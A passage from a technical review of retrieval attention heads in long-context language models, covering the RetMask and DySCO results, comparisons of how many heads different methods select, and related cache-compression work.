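In the Olmo models, the controls lowered scores and RetMask raised them slightly. This is what we would expect if the choice of heads matters, but the gains are about half a point and come from a single training run per model. Ma and Okazaki also chose each model's threshold using a version of HELMET itself that takes less compute. With the threshold they rejected, Qwen3 gained only 0.16 on that version and Olmo-3-7B-Think lost 0.49.

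They attribute the differences between models to how concentrated retrieval is. If a few heads do most of the copying, as in Llama, masking them produces much worse answers and so a clearer training signal. If many heads share the copying, the unmasked ones compensate. Four models are too few to establish this, but it fits the masking results, in which unmasked heads often took over.

The copy scores of Llama's masked heads rose by an average of 0.051, compared with 0.001 for all its other heads. This is the best evidence that the training reached its target. Scores on general tests of maths, coding and science rose or fell by a few points.

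### Letting a few heads direct the others

DySCO, a decoding method from Ye and colleagues, changes no model parameters. The relevant passage's share of attention shrinks in long texts, and DySCO uses QRHead heads to raise it. It does this in three steps, repeated for every token the model writes.

1. **Aggregation.** The model runs only as far as its middle layers. DySCO averages the attention weights of 16 QRHead heads and blends the result with the average from earlier steps, which gives every token in the text a relevance score.
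2. **Selection.** It takes the smallest set of tokens that holds 95% or 97.5% of the total relevance, up to 8,192 tokens.
3. **Rescaling.** The model runs again in full. This time every head in every layer adds log β to its attention scores for the selected tokens, where β is a constant above 1, and the model picks its next token from the result.

Adding log β to a token's attention score before the softmax multiplies its weight by β before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. If β were 2 and the only selected token had 10% of a head's attention, it would end up with 0.2/1.1, or about 18%.

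Ye and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B gained 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a set of reasoning questions about long documents, and 3.5 on CLIPPER, a set of claims about books. It also gained 3.5 on MRCR, which asks for one conversation among many similar ones. The first two results are better evidence because Ye and colleagues used MRCR to choose the method's settings.

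DySCO was also compared with two altered versions on Qwen3-8B. One takes its relevance scores from 16 random heads, and the other selects tokens once at the start and never updates the selection. In the path task, the model follows a chain of links through a list.

| Version | LongBench v2, 64K | Path task, 16K | Multiple-choice questions on novels, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 43.4 | 19 | 61 |
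| DySCO | 51.2 | 33 | 66 |
| Random heads | 47.0 | 20 | 63 |
| Tokens selected once | 47.5 | 23 | 64 |

On LongBench v2, random heads produce nearly half of the gain, so part of the benefit comes from sharpening attention on almost any plausible set of tokens. On the path task, they produce almost none of the gain, because the model needs a different link at every step and only heads that track the current step can supply it.

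DySCO doesn't always help. On the path task, Qwen3-32B scored 79 with it and 80 without it at 4,000 tokens, and Qwen3-8B scored 2 with it and 1 without it at 32,000. It also slows generation by a factor of about 1.7, from 6.1 to 3.6 tokens per second in the paper's test with a 100,000-token prompt. The extra computation is only 2.5% to 5% of what it takes to read such a prompt, but someone waiting for a long answer would notice the delay.

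The method changes what all the heads attend to, so its success shows that QRHead heads carry usable information about where to attend. It doesn't show that they do the copying, since other heads may be using that information.

### Useful groups and natural ones

Philosophers call a category a natural kind if it reflects a division that exists in the world regardless of why people sort things. A set of heads can be useful without being a natural kind. The four methods treat very different numbers of heads as special.

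| Method | Model | Heads chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuoAttention | Llama-2-7B | 256 of 1,024 | 25% |
| RTPurbo | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 210 of 1,536 | 14% |
| RetMask | Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 4% |
| DySCO | Qwen3-8B | 16 of 1,152 | 1.4% |

The methods use different models and detectors, and they also differ in which mistakes matter. A method that deletes cached text must protect every head that matters, but protecting a few extra heads uses only a little more memory. DySCO needs a few reliable heads and can miss the rest. Because one method can work with a generous set of heads and the other with a strict set, their success doesn't establish where the boundary between retrieval heads and other heads lies, or whether a sharp boundary exists.

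Heads within one selection also differ a great deal. In a 64,000-token text, one of RTPurbo's retrieval heads put 90% of its attention weight on 21 tokens, while another spread the same share over 24,621. The first could be copying a word, but the second covers more than a third of the text, which looks more like gathering information about a topic.

*RedKnot* (2026) separates heads by a different criterion. It is designed to reuse a passage's stored keys and values when the text before the passage changes, and it calls a cache head "global" if the head's contents change significantly as a result. Between 3.2% and 16.6% of the cache heads in three models were global.

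*Distance-KV* (2026) reports that how well a head retrieves depends on how far back the target is. It chooses what to keep in the cache by layer, head and distance together, rather than by head alone. If the finding holds generally, a head may be a retrieval head at some distances and an ordinary head at others.

Saving memory doesn't require separating retrieval heads from other heads, either. *AnchorKV* (2026) compresses every head's cache the same way. It stores a few tokens exactly and each of the others as a scaled copy of the most similar stored token. At 20-fold compression, it scored higher than every token-dropping method in the comparison did at 10-fold, across three model sizes and three long-context benchmarks.
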